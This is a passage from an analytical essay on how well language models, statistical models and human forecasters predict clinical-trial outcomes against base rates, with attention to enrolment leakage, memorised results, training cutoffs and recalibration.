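| Actual ÷ planned enrolment | 0.755 |
| Tree, all fields | 0.716 |
| Tree, without enrolment | 0.556 |

Planned enrolment, the only enrolment figure a forecaster would have, predicts trial outcomes no better than guessing. The ratio of actual to planned enrolment ranks the trials better than the tree does with every field, even though the ratio contains no forecast. Without enrolment, the tree loses about three-quarters of its skill above chance. The language models lose much less, between 0.024 and 0.051 of AUC, so most of their apparent skill comes from something else.

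Sponsors edit other fields too, but these edits gave the models almost no advantage. When Fezzi withheld enrolment and compared forecasts from the current record with forecasts from the first registered version, the AUCs differed by at most 0.014.

That result is mildly reassuring about Doane's neuroscience model, which used registry descriptions and reached an AUC of 0.74. Its underlying language model, BioBERT, dates from 2019 and the test trials ended in 2019 or later, so it can hardly have been trained on their results. The training labels are a likelier source of leakage. Doane took them from the CTO dataset, which uses later trials and approvals as evidence of success. If a drug's Phase II trial ended in 2017 and its Phase III trial began in 2020, CTO can count the first trial as a success because of the second. Training on that label gives the model information about the drug's future,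 which may include trials in the test set. The effect could be small, but splitting the trials by end date doesn't remove it.

### Trials that the models recognise

To measure memory, Fezzi gave each model a trial's design fields without the title, registry number or enrolment, and asked whether it recognised the trial and, if so, what the trial's name, registry number and outcome were.

The models reported recognising 89% to 99% of the trials, which is too many to be informative. A correct registry number is much better evidence of recognition, because a model can't work out an eight-digit number from a trial's design. Claude gave the correct number for 69% of the trials, GPT-5.5 for 63%, DeepSeek for 46% and Gemini for 43%.

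The models remembered outcomes less reliably. When a model gave a definite outcome, it was right 72% to 87% of the time, while always answering "completed" would have been right for 75% of the test trials. All four models remembered more trials as stopped than actually were. Even so, using the remembered outcomes as forecasts gave AUCs of 0.72 to 0.82.

In another version of the test, Fezzi gave the models only the trial's title and registry number and invited them to use their memory. Claude's AUC was 0.887, compared with 0.899 when it had the whole design except enrolment, and the other three models also scored within 0.016 of their earlier results. Adding the eligibility rules and endpoints to the trial's name did not measurably improve the models' predictions.

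Some of the skill may come from legitimate general knowledge about a class of drugs, since a title also names the drug and the disease. Claude's AUC was 0.919 on trials it could name and 0.849 on the rest. That gap does not measure the effect of memory, because a model can remember a trial without remembering its number.

The problem also affects tests that use the endpoint as the label. *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (Windisch, 2026) tested three models on 250 randomised cancer trials published between 2005 and 2023, of which 58.4% had met their primary endpoint. Given only the title, the models classified 79% to 88% of the trials correctly, but a few titles reported the result and others contained hints. Given only the article's DOI, a code that identifies a publication, they classified 63% to 67% correctly. That suggests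 they had memorised some of the results, although for two of the three models the interval extends below 58.4%.

Windisch also reversed the reported results in the abstracts, and the models followed the altered text 96% to 99% of the time. A model given evidence mostly uses it. A forecasting model has no results to read, so what it remembers can affect its answer more.

### Why the results date does not help

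A common way to check whether a model is remembering trials is to sort the test trials by the date their results were posted and see whether it does worse on the newest. Fezzi's models seem to pass. Claude's AUC without enrolment is 0.915 for results posted by 2022, 0.887 for 2023–24 and 0.886 from 2025 on. With the full record, the tree, which can't remember any trial, falls from 0.789 to 0.550, which suggests that the newer trials may be harder to predict.

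The check fails because the newest group isn't new to the models. Every test trial had finished collecting its main data by 16 December 2025, months before Claude's training cutoff of June 2026. All but one had finished before GPT-5.5's cutoff of 1 December 2025. The models recalled the exact registry numbers of 36% to 66% of the trials in the newest group. Because the models may have read about trials in all three groups, memory would produce a flat line across them.

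The tree's performance fell because small enrolment no longer indicated that a trial had been stopped, and the tree had little other information to use. In the oldest group, the median stopped trial had enrolled 63 patients and the median completed trial 311. In the newest group, the medians were 358 for stopped trials and 228.5 for completed ones. Results appear about a year after a trial ends, so stopped trials with recent results tend to have run for a long time before stopping.

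### Trials that ended after the cutoff

A fairer test needs outcomes from after the cutoff. Fezzi found 136 other cancer trials whose status first became final on or after 1 December 2025, and gave the models the last version of each record before that change, leaving out enrolment.

| Model | AUC, 675 test trials (166 stopped) | AUC, 136 final from December 2025 (35 stopped) | AUC, 43 of these final from July 2026 (9 stopped) |
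|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.899 | 0.722 | 0.824 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.844 | 0.647 | 0.587 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.828 | 0.590 | 0.521 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.716 | 0.574 | 0.634 |
| Tree | 0.556 | 0.566 | 0.507 |

Every language model did much worse on the 136 trials. Claude and GPT-5.5 remained better than chance, but the intervals for Gemini and DeepSeek included 0.5. Claude's lead over the tree was 0.156, with an interval from −0.007 to 0.305.

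Claude's training data could include 93 of the 136 trials, because its cutoff is later than GPT-5.5's. The registry is also slow to update. Twenty-seven of the trials had finished collecting their main data before 2024, and news of some may have been public for years.

Fezzi reports only AUCs for these trials, so we don't know whether the models' probabilities beat the base rate there. A rough calculation gives an upper limit on their skill. If a model's scores for completed and stopped trials follow two bell curves of equal width, and its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, an AUC of 0.722 corresponds to a Brier skill of about 12% over the best constant forecast, and 0.647 to about 5%. On the 675 older trials, Claude's skill without enrolment was 39%.

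The drop may not all be due to lost memory. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so the answers could not have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. A model's training data is legitimately more informative about the world just before its cutoff than about the world a year later. Zhang and Stadie prove that no number of scores alone can separate this effect from memory. Fezzi's later trials may also be harder for other reasons, since they were still running in late 2025 and did not need to have posted results.

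A score that holds steady after a model's training cutoff doesn't rule out memory either. In *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026), language models ranked possible drug targets, and their average AUC fell by only 0.007 after their cutoffs. This is consistent with the models relying on general biology, but doesn't prove that they did.

Zhang and Stadie also explain why a faint memory of a trial's outcome matters. In their model, remembering the outcome moves the forecast part of the way towards the truth. Suppose a forecast made without any memory of the outcome gives a trial a 75% chance of completing, and the trial stops early. The squared error is then 0.5625. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to zero, to 37.5%, the squared error falls by three-quarters, to 0.1406.

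Comparing models with different training cutoffs can separate memory from recency. A trial that ended between two cutoffs could be in the later model's training data but not the earlier one's. If memory explains the later model's lead, the lead should be larger on these trials than on trials neither model could have seen. Fezzi made three such comparisons, each using the 43 trials from July 2026 on as the unseen group.

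| Comparison | Trials only the first could have seen | Lead on those | Lead on the 43 unseen trials | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude over GPT-5.5 | 93 | +0.010 | +0.237 | −0.227 (−0.447 to −0.042) |
| Claude over Gemini | 43 | +0.074 | +0.302 | −0.228 (−0.468 to +0.013) |
| Gemini over GPT-5.5 | 50 | −0.122 | −0.065 | −0.057 (−0.254 to +0.154) |

All three differences are negative, the opposite of what we would expect if the models remembered outcomes. This is some evidence that Claude's lead over the other models doesn't come from memory, but it rests on very few trials. The unseen group has 9 stopped trials and 34 completed ones, so moving one stopped trial from the bottom of a model's ranking to the top changes its AUC by 1/9, or 0.11. Two or three trials could therefore account for Claude's whole lead of 0.237 over GPT-5.5. The test may also be too weak to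 detect memory, because training data usually contain little text from the last months before a cutoff.

*CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting contest that excludes any trial with a public result before a fixed date. Its software searches for early results in press releases, conference abstracts, blog posts, financial filings and registry entries. A researcher then checked 50 of the remaining trials by hand, spending two to four hours on each, and the only doubtful case was a LinkedIn post with a blurry photograph of a conference poster.

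They tested Claude Opus 4.5 on two sets of questions, one using results published between January 2025 and the model's August 2025 cutoff, and the other using later results. Opus 4.5 beat GPT-5 and o3-mini on most measures in the first set but trailed them on most in the second. They present this reversal as a sign of contamination. On questions about whether a trial met an endpoint, Opus 4.5's accuracy, averaged over the two possible answers so that guessing scores 50%, fell from 80% to 58%. But GPT-5, which they do not flag as contaminated, fell from 78% to 58%, so most of Opus 4.5's drop probably came from harder questions.

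### Where the base rate wins, and what recalibration repairs

Three of Fezzi's models beat the base rate's Brier score of 0.193 on the 675 test trials, before any correction for the enrolment leak or any outcomes the models remembered. DeepSeek scored 0.223, not much better than the 0.246 it would have scored by forecasting 100% for every trial. It answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials, and each wrong answer of this kind received the maximum penalty.

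Fezzi then rescored the same forecasts under stricter labels. The strictest version leaves out every stopped trial except those whose sponsor cited efficacy or futility. Of the remaining 541 trials, 94.1% completed. The base rate from the older trials scores 0.057 on this set, and none of the models' raw forecasts beats that.

| Forecaster | Completed or stopped, raw | Completed or stopped, recalibrated | Strictest label, raw | Strictest label, recalibrated |
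|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.193 | 0.185 | 0.057 | 0.056 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.089 | 0.041 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.129 | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.052 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.130 | 0.125 | 0.096 | 0.049 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.223 | 0.148 | 0.201 | 0.055 |

(The recalibrated constant is the completion rate of the test trials themselves, which Fezzi does not list as a competitor.)

The raw forecasts lose partly because the question changed. Fezzi asked the models whether each trial would complete, and their average answers ranged from 66% to 71%. Those were too low even for the original label, and much too low for the new one, under which 94% of trials complete. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) predicted that language models would overestimate trial success because journals publish mostly positive results. These forecasts don't settle whether that is true,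 because completion is a different label from success.

Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities without changing how it ranks the trials. Fezzi used Platt scaling, which converts each forecast f to the logarithm of its odds, applies a straight line and converts back:

L = ln(f ÷ (1 − f))

recalibrated forecast = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bL))

The number a moves all the forecasts up or down, and b widens or narrows their spread. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, a forecast of 90% becomes 75% and one of 99% becomes 91%, which helps an overconfident model. Fezzi estimated a and b on half the test trials, applied them to the other half, and then swapped the halves. Forecasts of 0% and 100% have infinite log odds, so Fezzi first moved them to 0.5% and 99.5%.

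Recalibration fixed most of DeepSeek's problem, lowering its score from 0.223 to 0.148. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini improved only a little on the original label because their probabilities were already reasonable. Under the strictest label, all four recalibrated models beat the base rate, which scores 0.057. But recalibration used information about the test trials' own completion rate, so the fair comparison is a constant forecast based on the same information, which scores 0.056. DeepSeek's score of 0.055 is practically equal to that.

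Recalibration can't remove leakage, and in practice it can make leakage harder to notice. Calibrating forecasts of new trials requires estimating a and b on old ones. If the model has memorized the old trials' outcomes, its confidence about them is justified, and the adjustment will leave that confidence in place for new trials, where it isn't justified. So a and b should be estimated on trials that ended after the cutoff.

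It also can't make a model's forecasts consistent. Fezzi asked each model to forecast the same 150 trials six times. Most forecasts moved by about two percentage points, but DeepSeek's jumped between 0 and 100 on 21% of the trials.

### A checklist

1. Use the earliest registry version of each trial. Carlisle (2022), in *Analysis of clinical trial registry entry histories*, warns that sponsors can change an entry at any time, and that the registry's standard download gives only the latest version. Carlisle's free software, cthist, collects the older ones, as does a similar package called ctrdata, described in *Aggregating and analysing clinical trials data from multiple public registers*. For a forecast made halfway through a trial, the right version is the last one before the forecast date. Where old versions are missing, leave enrolment out.

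2. Date each outcome by its first public mention, and keep only those that came after the model's release. Paleka and colleagues treat the release date as the safe limit because a stated cutoff is only a guideline. They got one version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, to describe a summit held that November, though it may have guessed from earlier reports of the plans. Telling a model to ignore later events is no substitute. In *TEMPO* (2026), a test on stock prices and court cases, models with that instruction still cited later share prices, and date filters on their searches often made the leakage worse.

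3. Ask the model for the trial's registry number. Count only exact matches, and report the scores for named and unnamed trials separately. A high share of matches means that the overall score is an upper limit on skill. A low share doesn't clear the model.

4. Keep all the trials of one drug on the same side of the split between training and test data. The reporting standard *REFORMS* (2023) gives the same advice for repeated samples from one patient. Fezzi trained a simple text model with the trials divided at random and got an AUC of 0.667. Keeping each drug programme together reduced it to 0.597, so over 40% of the apparent skill above chance had come from sister trials.

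5. Fix the base rate before running the model. Take it from earlier trials with the same label, phase and selection rules, and write it down along with the score that will decide the result. If the model's forecasts are recalibrated later, give the constant the same adjustment.

In neurology, the second item is the hardest to satisfy. About 29 Phase II Alzheimer's trials should report results in 2026, and at neurology's usual transition rate about eight of the drugs would advance. With so few outcomes, a model with a true AUC of 0.72 could easily score anywhere from 0.50 to 0.94. Narrowing that range to within about 0.1 of the true AUC would take roughly 150 outcomes, which is five years of Alzheimer's trials or three years of Phase II trials across neurology.

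## How forecasters have done against the base rate

Few forecasters of drug trials have published their score alongside the score of the base rate. Researchers who build statistical models mostly report AUC, and companies that sell forecasts mostly report how many of their predictions came true. Some publish enough detail to calculate the score of a constant forecast, and in two of these cases the constant forecast scores better than the model.

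### Statistical models

The MIT group that estimated the likelihood of approval at 13.8% also built an early large forecasting model from the same two databases, Pharmaprojects and Trialtrove. *Machine learning with statistical imputation for predicting drug approval* (Lo, Siah and Wong, 2019) describes the model, which predicted eventual approval. It used data on more than 6,000 drugs and nearly 20,000 trials, with gaps in the records filled by estimates. *Predicting drug approvals* (Siah, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) gives the model's AUC as 0.78 for programmes with Phase II data and 0.81 for those with Phase III data.

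The most useful inputs included the trial's outcome, so the model was forecasting after the Phase II result was known. That is much easier than forecasting for the Alzheimer's tablet, whose trial has just started. Suppose that 1,000 programmes finish Phase II and 450 of them meet their endpoints. Eventually 93 of the 1,000 win approval, including 84 that met their endpoints. A forecaster who knows only whether each programme met its endpoint gets an AUC of 0.75. The right base rates for this task are therefore the approval rates after a good result and after a bad one, which are 19% and 2% in this example.

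In October 2019 the drug company Novartis and the MIT group began a contest within Novartis on the same problem, using newer copies of the databases. More than 50 teams submitted about 3,000 models over two months. The data covered 6,901 programmes with Phase II trials, of which 796 (11.5%) won approval. The teams trained their models on programmes that had succeeded or failed before 2016, then forecast the outcomes of the 1,998 that were decided later. The winning team reached an AUC of 0.88 and the runner-up 0.84, against 0.78 for the MIT model retrained on the same data.

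Siah and colleagues scored the teams by log loss and compared them with the MIT model, but not with a constant forecast. In the training data, 610 of 4,903 programmes (12.4%) won approval. Forecasting 12.4% for each of the 1,998 test programmes gives a log loss of 0.314, even though only 9.3% of them won approval. Any team with a higher log loss did worse than this constant forecast.

Part of the winning margin also comes from the boundary effect described earlier, because recent failures reach the databases sooner than recent approvals. Among test trials that finished after 2018, the approval rate was only 1.8%. Both winning teams noticed this and lowered their forecasts for those trials. If 30% of the test programmes fell in that period, a forecaster who knew only the date would get an AUC of 0.63. Siah and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment has little practical value.

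They also acknowledge that some inputs reflected decisions the sponsor had already made. One was whether the drug had an international nonproprietary name, the generic name the World Health Organization assigns at a sponsor's request. Sponsors have little reason to request one for a drug they are about to drop, so a missing name was a strong sign of failure. The winners also relied on how many patients the Phase II trials enrolled compared with the average for the disease, which has the same weakness as the enrolment field in Fezzi's cancer trials.

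Siah and colleagues saw little evidence that the teams had tuned their models to the test set. They compared each team's score during the contest, on half of the test programmes, with its final score on all of them. But the final score includes the half already scored during the contest, so any real gap between the two halves appears at about half its size.

In the contest, among drugs whose trial had met its endpoints, those with an earlier approval for another disease were almost twice as likely to win approval as new compounds. An earlier approval raised the likelihood fivefold for cancer drugs in general and doubled it for other drugs. A forecaster can use an earlier approval to choose a closer reference class without any model, and it can't leak the result because the sponsor knows about it before the trial begins.

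HINT, which Fu and colleagues built on the TOP dataset, dates from the same period. TrialBench later provided a common set of trials for comparing such models. HINT and Doane's 2025 neuroscience model are the two that scored worse than a constant forecast, HINT on F1 and Doane's on the Brier score, although the constant that beat Doane's model was chosen with hindsight.

*Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research* (2026) describes a model that scores clusters of related research papers for signs that they will lead to a treatment. The researchers tested it on ten blockbuster drugs outside its training set, using only the information available at each date. Eight scored above the model's threshold before the year they were approved, seven of them at least two years ahead. Because the test included only successful drugs, it leaves open how the model compares with the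 base rate.

All ten were drugs that had already succeeded, so the test doesn't measure how often the model raises a false alarm. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 clusters lead to an approved drug and the model flags 16 of them, the same rate as its eight out of ten in the test. If it also flags 10% of the other clusters, 14% of its flags are right, compared with 62% if it flags 1% of them.

*DrugReasoner* presents a version of Meta's language model Llama that compares a small molecule with similar approved and unapproved ones, then answers "approved" or "unapproved" with a written reason. The answer includes no probability, so a tester can compare it only with a baseline that always gives the same answer, and an investor can't use it to calculate the drug's expected value.

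### The QLS forecasts and an Alzheimer's drug at 65%

BIO's 2021 report includes forecasts from QLS Advisors as well as base rates. QLS, which Lo co-founded, was one of the two data firms that produced the report with BIO. Its model estimates a probability of approval for each programme. When BIO sorted programmes by forecast, the observed likelihood of approval from Phase I ranged from 1.7% in the lowest fifth to 50.3% in the highest.

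A thirtyfold difference is much larger than the differences between therapeutic areas. But the two figures can't be the success rates of the top and bottom fifths of the programmes behind BIO's own 7.9%. Even if the three middle fifths did no better than the lowest, the average would be 11.4%. Either the QLS programmes were a different set, or the 50.3% comes from multiplying the top fifth's success rates at each phase. A rate of 84% at all four stages would produce it. In that case, a programme has a 50.3% chance only if it ranks in the top fifth at every stage, and far fewer than one in five do.

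The results by fifth show that the model ranks programmes well. They don't show whether its probabilities were accurate, or how much of the ranking came from information that appeared after the forecast date, which was the problem in the Novartis contest.

The report also gives an example forecast for one drug, an Alzheimer's treatment under regulatory review. The model put its chance of approval at 65%, compared with a historical rate of 83%. That historical rate is close to the share of neurology filings approved in 2006–2015; the share for 2011–2020 was 86.7%. The drug was almost certainly aducanumab, the only new substance for Alzheimer's disease the FDA was reviewing when the report came out in February 2021.

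Forecasters had good reason to go below the historical rate. In November 2020, none of FDA's eleven outside advisers had voted to accept the drug's one positive trial as primary evidence that it worked. FDA approved it anyway in June 2021 because it reduced amyloid.

The historical rate therefore scored better on this drug, with a squared error of 0.03 against the model's 0.12. This one result is weak evidence against the model, because an approval is only 1.3 times as likely if the true chance was 83% as if it was 65%. Even if the model's 65% was exactly right, the historical rate would score better whenever FDA approved the drug, which would happen 65% of the time.

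Reaching odds of 20 to 1 on which forecast is better would take about 35 drugs on which the two disagreed this much. Neurology had 161 exits from the filing stage between 2006 and 2015, about 16 a year, and the model would disagree this strongly with the base rate on only some of them. Biogen's later withdrawal of the drug doesn't count in the model's favour, because the outcome being forecast was approval.

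### People

According to Siah and colleagues, drug companies usually start from a historical rate and adjust it after an unstructured discussion of the project's risks. The people involved often have a stake in the project, and the evidence on how well such people forecast is discouraging.

Starting in 2013, Jonathan Kimmelman's group at McGill University asked the lead investigators of clinical trials to forecast whether their own trials would meet their primary endpoints, recruit as planned and close on time. The group closed its dataset in June 2019, when it had primary outcomes for about 100 trials. It found that the investigators were too optimistic about both scientific and operational outcomes (*Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*).

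The group worried that trials with good results might report sooner, so it repeated the analysis on the 104 trials for which it knew all three outcomes. This compares the three forecasts on the same trials but still leaves out trials that had not yet reported. If those trials did worse, the investigators were more overoptimistic about endpoints than the study found.

Forecasters who are too optimistic can score worse than the base rate. Suppose half of all trials meet their endpoints and investigators forecast 70% on average. A flat forecast of 70% has a Brier score of 0.29, against 0.25 for a flat 50%. To make up the difference, the investigators' forecasts would have to separate trials that succeed from those that fail with a resolution of 0.04. The imaginary Phase II model had the same resolution, and its probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated.

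An alternative is to make forecasters start from past cases. In the Human Forest method, they build their own reference classes from a database of historical programmes. Asked about an epilepsy pill in Phase II, one forecaster might look up neurology drugs from small companies, and another drugs that act on the same target. The database returns the share of each group that advanced. According to Grantome, a database of research grants, a project funded by the US National Science Foundation planned to compare the method with random forests on cancer drugs, and experts with generalists. *Human Forest vs. Random Forest in Time-Sensitive COVID-19 Clinical Trial Prediction* (Atanasov, Joseph and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods on COVID-19 trials.

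This design is useful because each forecast begins as a base rate, so scoring it against BIO's published table tests specifically whether forecasters choose better reference classes than the table's rows. A forecaster who favours a drug may keep searching until they find a class with the rate they hoped for. Averaging over many forecasters reduces that risk, provided they don't favour the same drug.

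Commercial forecasters have also compared people with software. BioSpace's *Man vs. Machine* reports an event at which Diviner, which sells human forecasts, and Molecular Health, which sells software forecasts, discussed ten recent trials. Ten trials are too few to rank the two companies, and the article gives only a few of the probabilities. Molecular Health, for example, gave zuranolone, a depression drug from Sage Therapeutics and Biogen, a 39% chance of success. The Phase III trial then met its endpoint, and Molecular Health admitted it had been wrong. Diviner's experts thought the drug's benefit at day 15 looked like a fluke, because it was smaller before and after that day.

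In 2023 the FDA approved zuranolone for postpartum depression but turned it down for major depression, the disease in that trial. The 39% was therefore a decent forecast of approval for major depression but a poor one for postpartum depression.

| Outcome for major depression | What happened | Squared error of 39% | Squared error of BIO's psychiatry rate, 2006–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme advances from Phase III to filing | yes | 0.37 | 0.20 (says 55.7%) |
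| Programme in Phase III wins approval | no | 0.15 | 0.24 (says 49.0%) |

### Language models and time-stamped forecasts

The language models that Fezzi tested did worse on cancer trials that ended after the earliest training cutoff, perhaps partly because they had little useful information. Of the nine sponsors that stopped one of the newest trials early, only one cited an interim look at the data. The others cited funding, recruitment, drug supply or their own decisions, which a description of the trial's design would rarely reveal.

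Endpoints may be no easier to predict, since Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did only a little better than guessing on the later endpoint questions in the CT Open contest. Stronger models have appeared since, but they still have only a short record of predicting future endpoints.

A company can avoid the problem of memory by recording its forecasts before the results come out. Formation Bio, which buys and develops drugs at or near the clinical stage, says it does this with a system called Delphi. The company's *Introducing Delphi* explains that several AI agents collect evidence on the drug's target, the drug itself, human genetics and similar past trials. Another agent weighs their findings and estimates the probability that the trial will meet its primary endpoint. The system stores each forecast in a time-stamped record that nobody can change.

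The announcement describes a forecast that came true for abdakibart in the skin disease hidradenitis suppurativa, a new antibody that Delphi rated above the base rate and that succeeded, and a case in which the system gave too little weight to evidence for a positive result. It does not give an overall score, and selected examples can't replace one, even when they include a mistake.

Delphi also updates its forecast whenever relevant evidence appears, so one trial can have many forecasts. The last one before the result will usually be the most accurate, partly because trials of similar drugs may have reported by then. But the forecast that matters to a buyer is the one available on the day of purchase. Anyone scoring Delphi should therefore fix a date for each trial in advance and compare the forecast with the base rate as both stood on that date.

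### Five out of six

The best-known public test so far involves BioinvestGPT, a Copenhagen start-up that simulates trials on virtual patients. In July 2026 it gave Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials before the results were known. In October, Beasley (2026) reported in *AI companies run virtual human drug trials, aim to improve success of human studies* that five of the first six forecasts had been correct.

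| Drug | Company | BioinvestGPT's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Del-desiran, for a rare muscular dystrophy | Novartis | insignificant benefit | missed its goal |
| Melanoma vaccine | Moderna and Merck | success | success |
| Wainua, for heart disease | AstraZeneca and Ionis | weak benefit | counted as correct |
| Ziltivekimab, for heart disease | Novo Nordisk | failure | failed |
| Pneumococcal vaccine | Vaxcyte | success | success |
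| Pelacarsen, for heart disease | Novartis | success | did not reduce heart attacks and strokes |

Unlike most of the others, this test is free of leakage, because a third party held the forecasts. The gap between forecast and result could be short, though. *Novo setback casts doubt on a new way to treat heart disease* (Gardner, 2026) reported ziltivekimab's failure on 31 July, the same month Reuters received the forecasts.

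Six forecasts are too few to show skill. Coin flips would get five or more of six right 11% of the time (7 of 64 possible outcomes). If ten companies each published six forecasts made by coin flip, there is a 69% chance that at least one would get five or more right, and that company would have a good record to advertise. The 95% interval for BioinvestGPT's true accuracy runs from 44% to 97%.

The Wainua forecast makes the count even less certain, because "weak benefit" could describe a trial that narrowly met its endpoint or one that narrowly missed. Without that forecast, the record is four out of five, and coin flips would do at least as well 19% of the time.

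A coin flip is also a weak baseline. Three of the six trials failed, or four if Wainua's counts as a failure, so always predicting failure would have been right three or four times. A forecaster who is right two times in three would get at least five of six right 35% of the time.

BioinvestGPT's correct del-desiran forecast went against the consensus, which makes it worth more to an investor than one that agreed with the market. Novartis's chief executive had predicted peak sales of 5 billion dollars a year, and the company's shares fell 11% when the trial missed its goal. But the pelacarsen forecast was wrong. Bragi Lovetrue, co-founder of the company behind BioinvestGPT, told Reuters that the model had the mechanism wrong because it ignored inherited differences in the size of the particle that the drug lowers. Fixing that may improve the next forecast of a similar drug, but it can't count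 towards the model's record.

How many trials would settle it depends on the opponent and on how good the company really is.

| True accuracy | Opponent | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | coin | 13 |
| 70% | coin | about 37 |
| 83% | forecaster who is right two times in three | about 45 |

(These numbers give the test about an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.)

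BioinvestGPT has predicted, in forecasts given to Reuters, that two Phase III trials of Biogen's litifilimab in lupus will fail, as will Phase II trials of Takeda's zasocitinib in Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis. The zasocitinib forecasts agree with the base rate, since only 31.7% of autoimmune programmes advanced from Phase II in 2006–2015, so getting them right would be little evidence of skill. The litifilimab forecasts go against the 62.2% Phase III rate for the same area. Biogen's Diana Gallagher points out that regulators have approved only two biologic drugs for lupus, so software that learns from history might predict failure for any new one. The forecast might therefore reflect only the base rate for lupus. Because the four trials test only two drugs, the results for each drug will probably be correlated and provide less information than four independent results.

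In December 2026 the company published ten more forecasts, on trials by seven Nordic drug companies, according to Puls Biznesu's *Kasandryczne prognozy dla AstraZeneki i Novo Nordisku. AI przewiduje niepowodzenie badań* (2026). The company also claimed to have predicted more than 90% of results correctly in its simulations. That figure is comparable with the five out of six only if the company ran all the simulations before the results came out.

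The 14 new forecasts are a better test than the first six. A coin would get 11 or more right only 2.9% of the time, so 11 would be good evidence that BioinvestGPT can beat a coin. But a forecaster who is right two times in three would get 11 or more about 26% of the time. Equally strong evidence that BioinvestGPT can beat that forecaster would take 13 out of 14, and even that threshold is a little too low because some of the trials are paired.
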